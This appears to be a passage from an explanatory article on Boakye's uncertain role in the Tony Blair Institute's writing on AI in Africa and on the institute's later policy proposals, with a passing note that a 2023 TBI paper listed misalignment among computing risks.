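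It is also unclear whether Boakye wrote any of TBI's later work on the subject, as no confirmed byline credits her. She is not among the six staff TBI thanked for contributing to the 2025 regulation paper, or the five it thanked for research on the 2023 computing paper. This is weak evidence against her authorship, since authors seldom thank themselves. The September 2023 article in African Business sounds like her, as it uses the $1.5 trillion figure and the Togo example and warns that AI is no panacea, but these could equally have been the institute's standard points by then.

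The Tony Blair Institute has since become more ambitious. Its *How a Pan-African Roadmap Can Unlock the Potential of AI* (2023) argued that national plans were not enough and called for an African Union strategy. According to African Business' *Africa's AI moment* (2025), by April 2025 the institute was proposing an "AI Financing Compact" to align investment with national development priorities, and it wanted African states to create AI as well as adopt it. That year it also called the technological revolution a necessity for survival and progress, stronger language than Boakye used on the podcast.

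Boakye has no recorded view on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Mackereth did not ask her about it, and the obstacles Boakye chose to discuss all concern the systems of the time. In its 2023 computing paper, TBI listed a related danger, misalignment, among the risks of greater computing power, meaning systems that do not do what their users and developers intended, but nothing connects that passage to Boakye.
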